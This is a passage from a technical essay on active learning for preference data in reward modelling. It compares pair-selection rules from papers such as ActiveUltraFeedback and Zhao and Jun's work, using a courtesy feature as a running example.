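After forty-four comparisons, this is 0.80 if Σ is the identity matrix and β = 0.5. One more pair that differs in courtesy alone would lower it by 0.056. A pair that differs by (1, −1, 0) would lower it by 0.028, and another pair of the original kind, in which the correct answer is longer, would lower it by only 0.001. A contrast matters less if the language model's responses hardly vary in that direction, because Σ appears in the formula.

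*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) leaves for future work a selection rule that directly targets the final language model's performance. The formula above is such a rule for the linear Gaussian case, but nobody appears to have tested it on a language model.

### Active learning and disagreement

Active learning uses a model fitted to the labels collected so far to choose new comparisons. A common rule is to request labels for the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most, but this can miss pairs that differ in courtesy if the ensemble's members share their starting weights.

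Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty language models answered each of about 60,000 prompts, and each rule in the table below chose two of the answers to each prompt for a language-model judge to compare. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen network supplied the rewards and uncertainties. On each resulting dataset, the team trained a new reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, and separately fine-tuned a language model with direct preference optimization. The table shows improvements over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

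| Pair selected | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average gain on four language-model tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| High and low scores under random draws from the posterior | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest plausible reward gap | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair improved the reward model by only 0.019 over random selection, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant. The language model fine-tuned on those pairs did worse than one fine-tuned on random pairs. The two rules that favour large gaps did much better, and language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match those trained on the full original dataset.

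Melikidze and colleagues explain that large gaps give a clearer training signal than comparisons between similar answers. Lopsided pairs can be informative despite the earlier warning about them, because a larger predicted gap lowers w but often comes with a larger feature difference u. For a single feature, the information w·u² is greatest when the reward gap is about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time, and declines beyond that point.

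Zhao and Jun recommend almost the opposite. They argue that uncertainty about a gap is worth reducing only if it leaves the ranking in doubt. Their simpler method selects the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the gap's confidence interval − |estimated gap|.

In a constructed problem with d independent features, one of which has a small weight ε, the number of labels needed, ignoring logarithms, is proportional to d/ε² when choosing by interval width alone and to d + 1/ε² under their rule. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200. The two papers differ partly in their goals, since Zhao and Jun want to rank every candidate pair correctly, while Melikidze and colleagues want a dataset that trains good models.

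Zhao and Jun's intervals contain no prior, so the interval for courtesy is infinitely wide until someone labels a pair that involves it. Adding a penalty can remove this safeguard. With λ = 200, two posterior standard deviations come to only 0.14, so if the estimated weight were 0.8, the rule would treat the preference for courtesy as settled before anyone had labelled such a pair.

The evidence from Bayesian heads is also mixed. Cercola and colleagues used one to choose comparisons for a 70-million-parameter model, with another reward model in place of human labelers. With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting reached 59.7% accuracy, against 56.1% for random selection. With 3,500, accuracy was 63.5% against 54.9%, but these figures came from a single run. The best setting in that run chose strong rival answers and ignored the variance of the predicted preference. The setting that used only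 this variance reached 58.7%, so most of the improvement did not come from seeking uncertain comparisons.

According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many of these methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and researchers have not fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks. Resolution calculated at one set of weights has the same limitation.

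A developer can also obtain extra judgments while the language model is training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger language model and uses its verdicts immediately in the training signal. Like pessimism, this method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, because a pair whose uncertainty is underestimated would never reach the judge.

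Active learning normally selects from existing responses. If all of them are courteous, no selection rule can yield a comparison between courtesy and curtness, so the developer has to write a curt response. A resolution of zero for this contrast shows that the new pair is worth labeling.
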